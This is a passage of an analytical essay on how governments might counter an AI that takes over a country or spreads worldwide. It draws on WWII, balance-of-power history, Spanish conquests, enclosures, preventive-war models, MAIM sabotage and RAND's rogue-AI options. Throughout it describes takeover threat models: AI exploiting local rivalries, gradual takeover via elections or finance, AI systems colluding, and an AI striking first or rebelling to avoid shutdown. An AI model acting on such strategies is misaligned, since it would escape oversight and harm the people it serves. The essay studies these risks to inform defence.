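Between 1938 and 1941 Axis output grew by about 10 per cent a year, even counting what Germany gained by occupying France. The Allies' potential lead therefore shrank only from 2.4 times Axis output to 2.0 times while they hesitated. Waiting was terrible for the people Germany conquered in the meantime, but the eventual coalition was still strong enough to win.

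Suppose instead that an AI-run country doubles its strength every year, while the combined strength of the countries that might oppose it grows by 3 per cent. Each year of delay multiplies their relative strength by 1.03/2, or 0.515. If they start out R times as strong as the AI-run country, then after t years they are

R × 0.515^t

times as strong. The table applies this to the actual delays before December 1941. In the middle column the coalition begins with the Allies' lead of 1938. In the last column the AI-run country begins with 1 per cent of the world's strength, and everyone else eventually joins the coalition against it.

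| Length of delay | Coalition starts 2.4 times as strong | Coalition starts 99 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 99 |
| Invasion of Poland to Pearl Harbor (2.3 years) | 0.5 | 22 |
| Munich to Pearl Harbor (3.2 years) | 0.3 | 12 |
| Rhineland to Pearl Harbor (5.75 years) | 0.05 | 2.2 |

With the lead the Allies had, the coalition would fall behind after about sixteen months. If it waited as long as the Allies did after Germany remilitarised the Rhineland, its enemy would be almost twenty times as strong. Against a very small country, even that delay would leave the rest of the world about as far ahead as the Allies were at their low point in 1941. But a coalition also needs time to mobilise. If it took two more years to turn its factories over to war, roughly as long as the United States took, its strength would fall from 2.2 times the enemy's to 0.6 times.

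Doubling every year is an assumption, and the real rate might be much lower. The coalition might also grow faster than 3 per cent if it used its own AI, and if it grew as fast as its enemy, waiting wouldn't weaken it. But it would have to trust that AI, which would be harder for governments that had just watched AI take over another country.

### How typical was 1941?

Many scholars of international relations have treated Hitler's defeat as an example of a general rule that when one state threatens to dominate all the others, they combine against it and preserve a balance of power. The usual evidence is European and includes the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and imperial Germany.

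*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked for the rule elsewhere, comparing eight cases covering more than 2,000 years. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the method and the cases, which include ancient Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification in 221 BCE, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

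They set fairly strict criteria. A state exercises hegemony over another if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy, and a system is hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. An alliance counts as balancing only if its members aim to check the state that might dominate the whole system, so a king who sides with that state against a troublesome neighbour is doing the opposite. Arming, reforming the government and copying the leading state's methods can also count as balancing if they have the same purpose.

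By these criteria, the cases Kaufman and colleagues studied ended in hegemony "over and over again". They could have declared the theory false on that basis, but they also checked whether states had tried to balance. Many had, but their efforts often failed to prevent hegemony.

In 853 BCE, about a dozen kings fought an Assyrian army together at Qarqar, in Syria, and apparently stopped its advance. A little over a century later, Israel and Damascus threatened the smaller kingdom of Judah, and Judah's king paid Assyria to attack them. Assyria conquered Damascus, then Israel, and made Judah a dependency. In China, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the farthest from Qin, stood aside while the other five fell, and then surrendered.

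Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons for such failures. Each threatened state would rather let another do the fighting, and nobody can be sure early on which rising power is the most dangerous. The rising power can bribe officials or offer one neighbour a share of another's land. Reforms that would make a state stronger usually hurt someone powerful inside it. All of these problems would apply to governments facing an AI-run country, and a persuasive AI could exploit most of them better than Qin did.

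A balance of power is more likely to survive when new powers enter from outside. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who thought the European balance had survived because outsiders, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly joined in to restore it. That describes 1941 very well, since Hitler had almost won within Europe.

*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four books on the balance of power, concludes that balance isn't the normal condition of international politics. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, Nexon's summary of the review on the blog Duck of Minerva, allows that a weak version of the theory might survive, in which states try to balance but don't necessarily achieve it. The weak version would offer little comfort to a coalition against AI, which would need its attempt to succeed.

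The findings can't be turned into odds, however, because there are only eight cases, ancient kings had no telephones or satellites, and some of these systems stayed divided for centuries before one state won. Europe's record is also evidence, even though Napoleon had Austrian and Prussian troops with him when he invaded Russia in 1812.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries European states frequently formed coalitions against a dominant power on the continent. States allied much less often against the leading sea power, and were more likely to ally with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets and don't threaten to annex other great powers. An AI-run country that sold excellent goods and invaded nobody would look like a sea power, so other states might compete for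 its friendship.

### When local powers joined the invader

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a worse precedent for the defenders, because many people who might have resisted the invaders helped them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. The city-state of Tlaxcala fought him at first and then joined him against its old enemy, the Aztec Empire. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men in 1532, just after the Incas had fought a civil war. Several peoples whom the Incas had conquered took his side.

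In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these cases to argue that AI might not need overwhelming superiority to take over the world. He also cited Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. Kokotajlo thought that in each case a small force with a modest lead in technology, and more skill or experience in exploiting local rivalries, gained power over far larger and richer populations. An AI with similar advantages might therefore succeed while still controlling only a small part of the world's wealth.

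One objection is that the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas owed much to disease. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, and an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor. Kokotajlo included Albuquerque partly to answer this objection, since Europeans brought no comparable epidemic to India or Malacca. But Albuquerque took ports and shipping routes, while most people in the interior stayed under their own rulers. A misaligned AI might also make a disease, so the role of disease in these conquests doesn't clearly mean that defenders would do better against an AI.

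He also chose expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The Mapuche in southern Chile held off the Spanish for more than two centuries. Small invading forces presumably usually failed, though an AI able to copy itself could make many attempts. Cortés and Pizarro could also call on ships, reinforcements and the authority of a large empire, and an AI on its own might have none of these.

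The alliances are more relevant here. Tlaxcala's leaders weren't simply fooled, because they had good reasons to hate the Aztecs and their city kept some privileges under Spanish rule for generations. They thought they were using a few hundred foreigners to defeat the strongest power they knew. Kaufman and colleagues mention the general danger that balancing against an existing hegemon may help a new one to rise. A government that feared the United States or China might likewise welcome help from an AI-run country, and the deal could look sensible for years.

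People today have a warning that Tlaxcala lacked, since they know what happened in Mexico, and many already worry about AI. Some of the Aztecs' neighbours also hated them for demanding tribute and captives for sacrifice. A dominant power that treats its neighbours decently gives them less reason to help someone else overthrow it.

### Losing land lawfully

The LessWrong commenter who compared a robot economy to a powerful landlord was thinking of the English enclosures, which are a better comparison for a gradual takeover than any war is. Over several centuries, landowners fenced off the open fields where villagers had farmed strips, and ended the villagers' rights to graze animals or gather fuel on common land.

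From 1489 the Crown passed laws against enclosures that emptied villages, and it sent commissioners to investigate offenders. The laws had limited effect, partly because local landowners had to enforce them. In the eighteenth century, however, Parliament became the main instrument of enclosure. The owners of most of the land in a parish, by value, asked for a private act, and commissioners then redistributed the fields. Between 1604 and 1914 Parliament passed more than 5,200 such acts, which covered about a fifth of England.

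Villagers who could prove a legal right usually received some land in exchange. It was often a small plot that they couldn't afford to fence, so many sold it. Labourers who had used the common by custom alone often got nothing. The process respected property on paper, but it protected people with large holdings and good documents much better than the rest.

People did revolt against enclosure. In 1549 about 16,000 rebels under Robert Kett, many of them angry about enclosures and landlords' use of the commons, captured Norwich before a royal army defeated them. In 1607 crowds across the English Midlands filled in ditches and tore down hedges, and landowners' forces killed around 40 of them at Newton in Northamptonshire. At West Haddon in 1765, organisers advertised a football match, and the crowd that turned up pulled down and burned the new fences. Some protests delayed an enclosure or improved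 its terms. But landowners enclosed one parish at a time, so the people affected seldom all had the same reason to act at the same time, and those whose own commons were safe could stay at home.

A gradual AI takeover might likewise proceed one industry or profession at a time. But people who lost the commons could usually find some way to earn a living, often a bad one, because landowners still needed labourers and towns offered other work. Their descendants eventually won votes and unions because employers and governments needed them. People displaced by AI might have neither other work to turn to nor the leverage to win such rights.

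### How far the comparison fits

The wartime comparison would be strongest if AI openly took over one small country without nuclear weapons, then began attacking its neighbours while the great powers could still do without AI. The comparison is weaker if any of these conditions is not met.

Visible aggression eventually united Hitler's enemies, but only after they had tolerated a good deal of it. In March 1938, after local Nazis had taken over Austria's government, German troops marched in to cheering crowds, and other countries only protested. An AI takeover through an election or a popular adviser would look more like Germany's annexation of Austria than its invasion of Poland. It would probably provoke even less reaction than the annexation did, since no foreign army would have crossed a border.

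Germany also had territory. The Allies knew where its factories were, and they knew the war in Europe was over when they had taken Berlin and the German armed forces had surrendered. The comparison fits Turchin's scenario fairly well in this respect, because an AI that depended on power stations and a few data centres would have territory too. It stops fitting if the AI has copies running in the coalition's own countries, because capturing its main data centres might then achieve little, and governments would have to search their own networks while fighting a war.

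Independent industry was probably the Allies' greatest advantage. German bombers couldn't reach Detroit, and the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 factories east, out of the German army's path. None of those factories needed German permission to operate. A modern coalition might find that its factories, banks and air defences ran on software from the country it was fighting, or on copies of the same model. Even if it were twice as rich as its enemy, it might be unable to use much of that wealth. Countries can reduce this risk in advance by keeping separate systems and people who know how to run things by hand, but they would have to pay for them during years when they seemed unnecessary.

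The Allies had time because their enemy grew by about 10% a year and had to fight across seas and enormous distances. A coalition that formed late would still have a reasonable chance against an AI-run country that grew at a similar rate. If the country doubled every year, governments would have to decide whether to fight while it still looked weak, when it would be hardest to persuade voters that a war was worthwhile.

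Finally, Germany never built a nuclear weapon. The Allies could bomb its cities, invade it from both sides and insist on unconditional surrender without risking the destruction of London or Moscow in return. If an AI took over a country that already had a nuclear arsenal, its opponents would run that risk from the first day of the war.

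## What could nuclear-armed states do by force?

Governments would have to know where an AI was before they could attack it. Bombing any one country would do little against an AI with copies all over the world. Force looks more promising against an AI-run country, since missiles can reach its data centres, but governments might have to attack before the country had done them any harm, and it might have nuclear weapons.

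### The case for attacking early

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model of war to ask when people and AI systems might have this motive. He considers AI that has roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's. He leaves out vastly stronger AI because it would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

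The model starts from the puzzle of why two sides would fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose a state and its opponent are competing for something worth 1. The state would win a war with probability p. Fighting would destroy a share d of the prize, and the winner would take the rest. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its opponent. These add up to only 1 − d, so some peaceful split always leaves both sides better off.

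For example, if the state has a 0.8 chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, war is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the state and 0.16 to its opponent. Both should prefer any agreement that gives the state between 0.64 and 0.84.

Now suppose the opponent is a growing AI-run country, and the state's chance of winning will later fall to 0.3. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the value at stake lies in the present and 90 per cent in the future, and that a war now would settle who gets both, while destroying 20 per cent of each. The state has two options:

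- If it attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- If it waits, the AI-run country might let it have everything in the present, which is worth 0.1. But the AI-run country could later expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the future from a war, so it would leave the state no more than 0.44. That is worth 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.4, and brings the total to 0.5 at best.

So the state attacks, even though both sides would prefer a permanent settlement. If they split everything 70 to 30 for good, the state would get 0.7 instead of 0.64, and the AI-run country would get 0.3 instead of 0.16. But the state knows that the AI-run country could demand more once it was stronger, so the settlement is only worth signing if the AI-run country can commit to keeping it.

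Goldstein explains why that would be hard. The AI might accept an off-switch under foreign control, or a limit on improving its own systems. But either concession would weaken the AI, so the two sides would be bargaining over the balance of power that decides who wins later.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows when one of them changes at a time.

| Assumption | Value of attacking now | Most the state can get by waiting | Better choice |
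|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.64 | 0.50 | Attack |
| Chance of winning falls only to 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.78 | Wait |
| Half the value lies in the present | 0.64 | 0.72 | Wait |
| War destroys 60 per cent | 0.32 | 0.75 | Wait |

The figures for waiting are based on the generous assumption that the AI-run country gives up everything it couldn't win by force. If it gave up only what the state could later win by force, waiting would be worth 0.21 if war destroys 60 per cent, and the state would attack. A government's decision might therefore depend as much on how it expects an AI to treat a weaker neighbour as on its view of the war.

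Whether the state attacks also depends on how quickly power shifts. With the other original figures unchanged, it attacks only if its later chance of winning will be below 0.5. Goldstein cites an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that states may be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts smoothly, because the stronger side can compensate the weaker one at each stage. This would keep the peace during a gradual takeover, but a government could lose most of its power that way without ever having a good reason to fight.

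Goldstein expects AI to change the balance more abruptly than that. Developers can make AI more capable by adding data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. He also notes that the growing side can foresee an attack and strike first. An AI that expected people to shut it down would have a motive to strike first even if it would rather have cooperated.

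Wars can also start because both sides are too confident. If the state thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning and the AI-run country thinks its own chance is 0.6, they will insist on shares of at least 0.64 and 0.48, which add up to more than the whole. Goldstein thinks mistakes like this are especially likely with AI. Nobody has fought such a war before, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how it would fight one. Each side might also bluff. Leaders who assume that AI will always be an obedient tool would put their own chance of winning at 1 and see no reason to negotiate.

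States have sometimes used force preventively. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb. However, the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*) but did not act, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Britain and France also waited to act against Hitler, though they had better reasons to act early than the United States had against China.

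Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States or China would start a war over a rival's AI programme. Leaders have no experience of AI far more intelligent than people and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme, and leaders would struggle to justify risking nuclear war over something that looked harmless. They think war would become more likely if one country's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

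They are writing about rivals run by people. A government would find it easier to justify attacking a country that an AI had openly taken over. But a country that an AI ruled secretly, through a popular president, would look like an ordinary successful rival, so all their doubts would apply.

### If the AI inherits a nuclear arsenal

In the example above, a war that destroyed 60 per cent of what was at stake was usually not worth starting, and a nuclear war could easily destroy that much. An AI that took over a nuclear-armed country would therefore gain much of the protection that nuclear powers already have. It would only have to convince other governments that some of its missiles would survive an attack and reach their cities, even if it couldn't win a nuclear war.

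Deterring the AI in return might be harder. Nuclear powers deter each other partly by threatening each other's people, and an AI might not care what happened to the people it ruled. Its opponents would have to threaten things it needed, such as data centres, power stations and chip factories. Goldstein points out that data centres may be in cities, where attacking them would kill many civilians, including people the attackers hoped to free.

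The AI's own threat to retaliate might also be more believable than a human leader's, because it could remove the officers who might refuse to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. But until the AI had automated its arsenal, it would need those officers to obey. A foreign government might achieve more then by persuading them to disobey than by bombing, much as Serbian protesters achieved more by winning over the police than they could have by fighting them.

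If both sides could retaliate, neither could safely attack the other, as in the Cold War. This stalemate would be far better than a nuclear war. It would also suit the AI-run country if that country was growing faster than its opponents, because it could use the time to become self-sufficient and look for ways to disarm them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might undermine a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might find submarines that are now almost impossible to detect, locate mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that other states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. AI might also help states hide and protect their weapons.

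Simple arithmetic supports Fearon's view, at least until the attacker is almost perfect. Suppose a state has 50 hidden launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers that survive on average | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would still face about a 39 per cent chance of retaliation. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If all 50 relied on one communications network and the attacker could disable it, the number of launchers would hardly matter. So a state worried about AI could do more for its safety by giving its forces separate, simpler means of communication than by building more missiles.

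Rendall and colleagues warn that governments that feared a disarming strike might launch too quickly in a crisis, even if they could still retaliate. An AI-run country that others believed was good at finding submarines could provoke a war it wanted to avoid.

If fighting broke out, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein describes this as an assurance problem, like the one two states face when deciding whether to restrain their AI. In his example, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

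People have often managed this without an explicit agreement, by stopping at a border or a coastline, or by not using gas because the enemy hadn't. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points. They work best when both sides have similar things to lose, and Goldstein fears that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory comparable to its opponents'. He considers unusual remedies, such as giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of data centres.

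An AI-run country would be a less extreme case, since it would have borders and cities that everybody recognised. Its opponents could at least tell the AI which line they would not cross, though they couldn't be sure that it valued the territory behind that line.

### Threatening AI projects with sabotage

Some people want states to stop the most dangerous AI projects early, because bombing a country already run by AI would be so dangerous. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. He wrote that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one.

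Hendrycks and colleagues think states will make threats of this kind even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His co-authors are Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who was head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government should fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. An uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, and a controlled one might let the rival dominate everyone else. Competitors would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and because each side knows this, neither should try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

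The threats would rise in steps, so that a rival had a chance to back down:

1. Spying on AI developers
2. Secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the resulting model performs badly
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider attacks, including on things that have nothing to do with AI

They think a state would find it very hard to protect itself. A data centre large enough for this work is difficult to hide, and building it underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally. To keep the threats from escalating, they propose that governments build large data centres far from cities, explain in advance what they would respond to, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary data centre by mistake.

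Their main example of a project worth sabotaging is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. If one system could do research at a hundred times human speed, a developer could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if AI progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take one year.

#### Would anyone know when to act?

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), agrees that states would respond, but argues that the scheme lacks a usable red line. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no particular day when a rival crosses the line. Once AI is doing the research, progress might also be too fast for anyone to respond. And a foreign government would have to judge this from outside, when even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has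 an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the scheme assumes.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

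Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

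The power grid is only a partial parallel. Everyone would know if the grid failed, so only the response would be uncertain, whereas with automated research the other government might not know that anything had happened. As with a gradual takeover, the change would be hard to recognise, and here a mistake could also start a war.

#### Would sabotage be enough?

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. He says that Stuxnet, the most famous such operation, probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges that the computer worm could have reached. AI developers keep earlier versions of their models and can go back to them. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

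Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. If success would be worth a hundred times what the programme cost, carrying on is worth the risk unless sabotage succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

That calculation leaves out the possibility that the programme's makers lose control of the AI if they succeed. Leaders who thought this likely would have much less to gain, so fairly unreliable sabotage might deter them. The scheme therefore works best against governments that already fear superintelligence, which are the ones that least need deterring.

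Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence is useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of research. If it refused inspections and kept going despite repeated warnings, other states would know much more about its intentions. They add that the race to superintelligence would cause most of these dangers whether or not anyone adopted their scheme.

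In the preventive war example, the state preferred to wait if its later chance of winning stayed above 0.5, so sabotage that kept an AI-run country from growing too fast might remove the reason to fight. But this depends on the sabotage staying on the lower steps of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if AI projects became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, governments would have only missiles left to threaten them with, which would be dangerously unstable.

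Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are only months apart. They also argue that states may not be able to tell who sabotaged them, which would weaken any threat to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They also point out that their scheme relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur. That is a fair answer about deterrence, but a victim might still retaliate against the wrong country.

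Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Satellites and inspectors can see both, and the earlier line would leave years rather than weeks to respond. But the world would give up, or at least postpone, many benefits of advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States should focus on avoiding a strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

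Even with all these changes, the scheme could fail to catch a gradual takeover. It targets projects to build superintelligence and deliberately spares data centres that provide everyday services. An AI-run hedge fund would look like an everyday service, so states watching each other's training runs could easily miss it.

### An AI without a territory

If an AI had spread to computers everywhere, there would be no single project to sabotage or capital to capture. In an exercise run by Smith and colleagues, players facing such an AI doubted that the government could shut down enough of the affected machines. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for RAND, examines what the United States might do about an AI of this kind.

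He considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He also assumed that the AI was an imminent threat to humanity and could already keep going without people. The remaining options were nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools.

#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can damage the equipment connected to them. The pulse could disable electricity grids, telephones and computers over a wide area without destroying cities. A nuclear-armed state would hope to destroy enough of the equipment the AI was running on to stop it.

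Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it would therefore take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

He offers this as an extreme example, and the number would be smaller if a weaker pulse were enough or the AI depended on fewer places. Covering the mainland United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100. The explosions would also have to be spread out in time, because the atmosphere has to recover after each one.

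The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, so 150 isn't impossible, though the warheads would need suitable designs and missiles. Vermeer has a more serious doubt about the effect, because buildings and built-in protection weaken the pulse by different amounts, and nobody could find out how much it would damage real equipment without trying it. The damage to people would be much more certain, since hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries all need electricity. The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting, and a government might not be able to know that in advance.

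Other nuclear powers would also see American warheads exploding above their territory and their electricity failing. Vermeer writes that this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack unless the United States had communicated with them beforehand and credibly signaled its intentions. Even friendly countries might retaliate. A phone call beforehand would help only if they believed what they were told. A government hearing about a rogue AI for the first time would have minutes to decide whether the explanation was true, a trick by the Americans, or a trick by the AI.

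Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a workable option. If the AI depends on particular data centres, he thinks cutting off their electricity would be better.

#### Shutting down the internet

Nuclear-armed states could try to shut down the internet worldwide to stop the AI from spreading further and keep its copies from working together. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and it has no single off switch. It has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States, so an American president couldn't simply order them to stop.

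Some internet exchange points carry far more traffic than others, so a government could cause very serious disruption without reaching them all. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably stop a capable AI. At best it would contain the AI, because every existing copy would remain. People would then have to organise their removal without the internet, while banks, emergency services and power companies also struggled without it. Countries that had practised running essential services offline would suffer less and could keep the internet off for longer.

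#### Using AI against AI

Vermeer discusses two kinds of AI tool that nobody has yet built for use against a rogue AI. What he calls digital vermin would spread from computer to computer, using up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

He considers these tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. A hunter/killer AI would have an important advantage, because governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it had broken into. But to win, it might need as much independence as its opponent, and then people might lose control of it too. Limits strict enough to keep it safe might make it too weak to be useful.

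If a government had to use all of these measures, Vermeer would start with the AI tools, then add restrictions on the internet, and keep the nuclear pulse as a last resort. He thinks even the combination might fail. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is far more important than responding to one.

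This bleak result partly follows from his assumptions. He excluded anything that needed long negotiations, as well as local measures such as disconnecting particular networks or data centres. He expects those local measures to work better if many governments take them on the same day, under a plan agreed beforehand, than if one country acts alone. He also assumed that the AI no longer needed people, so he had no reason to consider strikes and power cuts. An AI that still depended on human engineers would be vulnerable to both.

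### Would AI systems take the same side?

The idea of a hunter/killer AI relies on some AI systems fighting for people, but much of the fear of a takeover is based on AI systems working together against people. Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat all of humanity, for example, depends on this cooperation.

Goldstein describes how AI systems might learn to cooperate in stages. They could begin with something like a strike at a company that uses them, then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they might vote on common decisions, defend each other, and finally collect taxes. They wouldn't necessarily need a government, because many identical copies could act together without one. Many might also share short-term goals, since an AI with almost any long-term aim has a reason to avoid being switched off.

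But AI systems with different aims would also be rivals. If two of them sought control of the world's computers for their own purposes, each may be a greater threat to the other than people are, and either might help people stop the other. Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany for much the same reason.

A plot between different AI systems would also face the problems that discourage human rebels. Goldstein borrows an example from Schelling, in which twenty people face one man with six bullets. They could overpower him by rushing him together, but anyone who rushes alone will be shot. An AI considering a revolt would have to judge whether the others would join it or report it.

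Suppose a plot needs ten AI systems, and each has a 20 per cent chance of warning people. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them warns anyone is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If they are ten copies of one model that always make the same decision, the chance is 80 per cent. A country is therefore safer if its AI systems differ from each other, which is why Goldstein recommends a wide range of designs. Buying from ten companies would help much less if all ten had trained their models in nearly the same way.

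People could also give AI systems reasons to side with humans. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose in a war. Goldstein also suggests giving them some legal and political rights within existing countries, so that they might identify with those countries instead of with other AI systems. These measures might make revolt less attractive to an AI that was roughly as powerful as people. But they would also give AI systems more money and influence, which is how a gradual takeover would proceed, and an AI that expected to become much stronger might accept the rights and rebel later.

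People also couldn't easily tell which AIs were really helping them. An AI that reported a rival's plot might be loyal, or it might be removing a competitor. If a government relied on one AI to defeat another and could no longer switch off the winner, it might end up under that AI's control, much as Tlaxcala came under Spanish rule after helping Cortés defeat the Aztecs.
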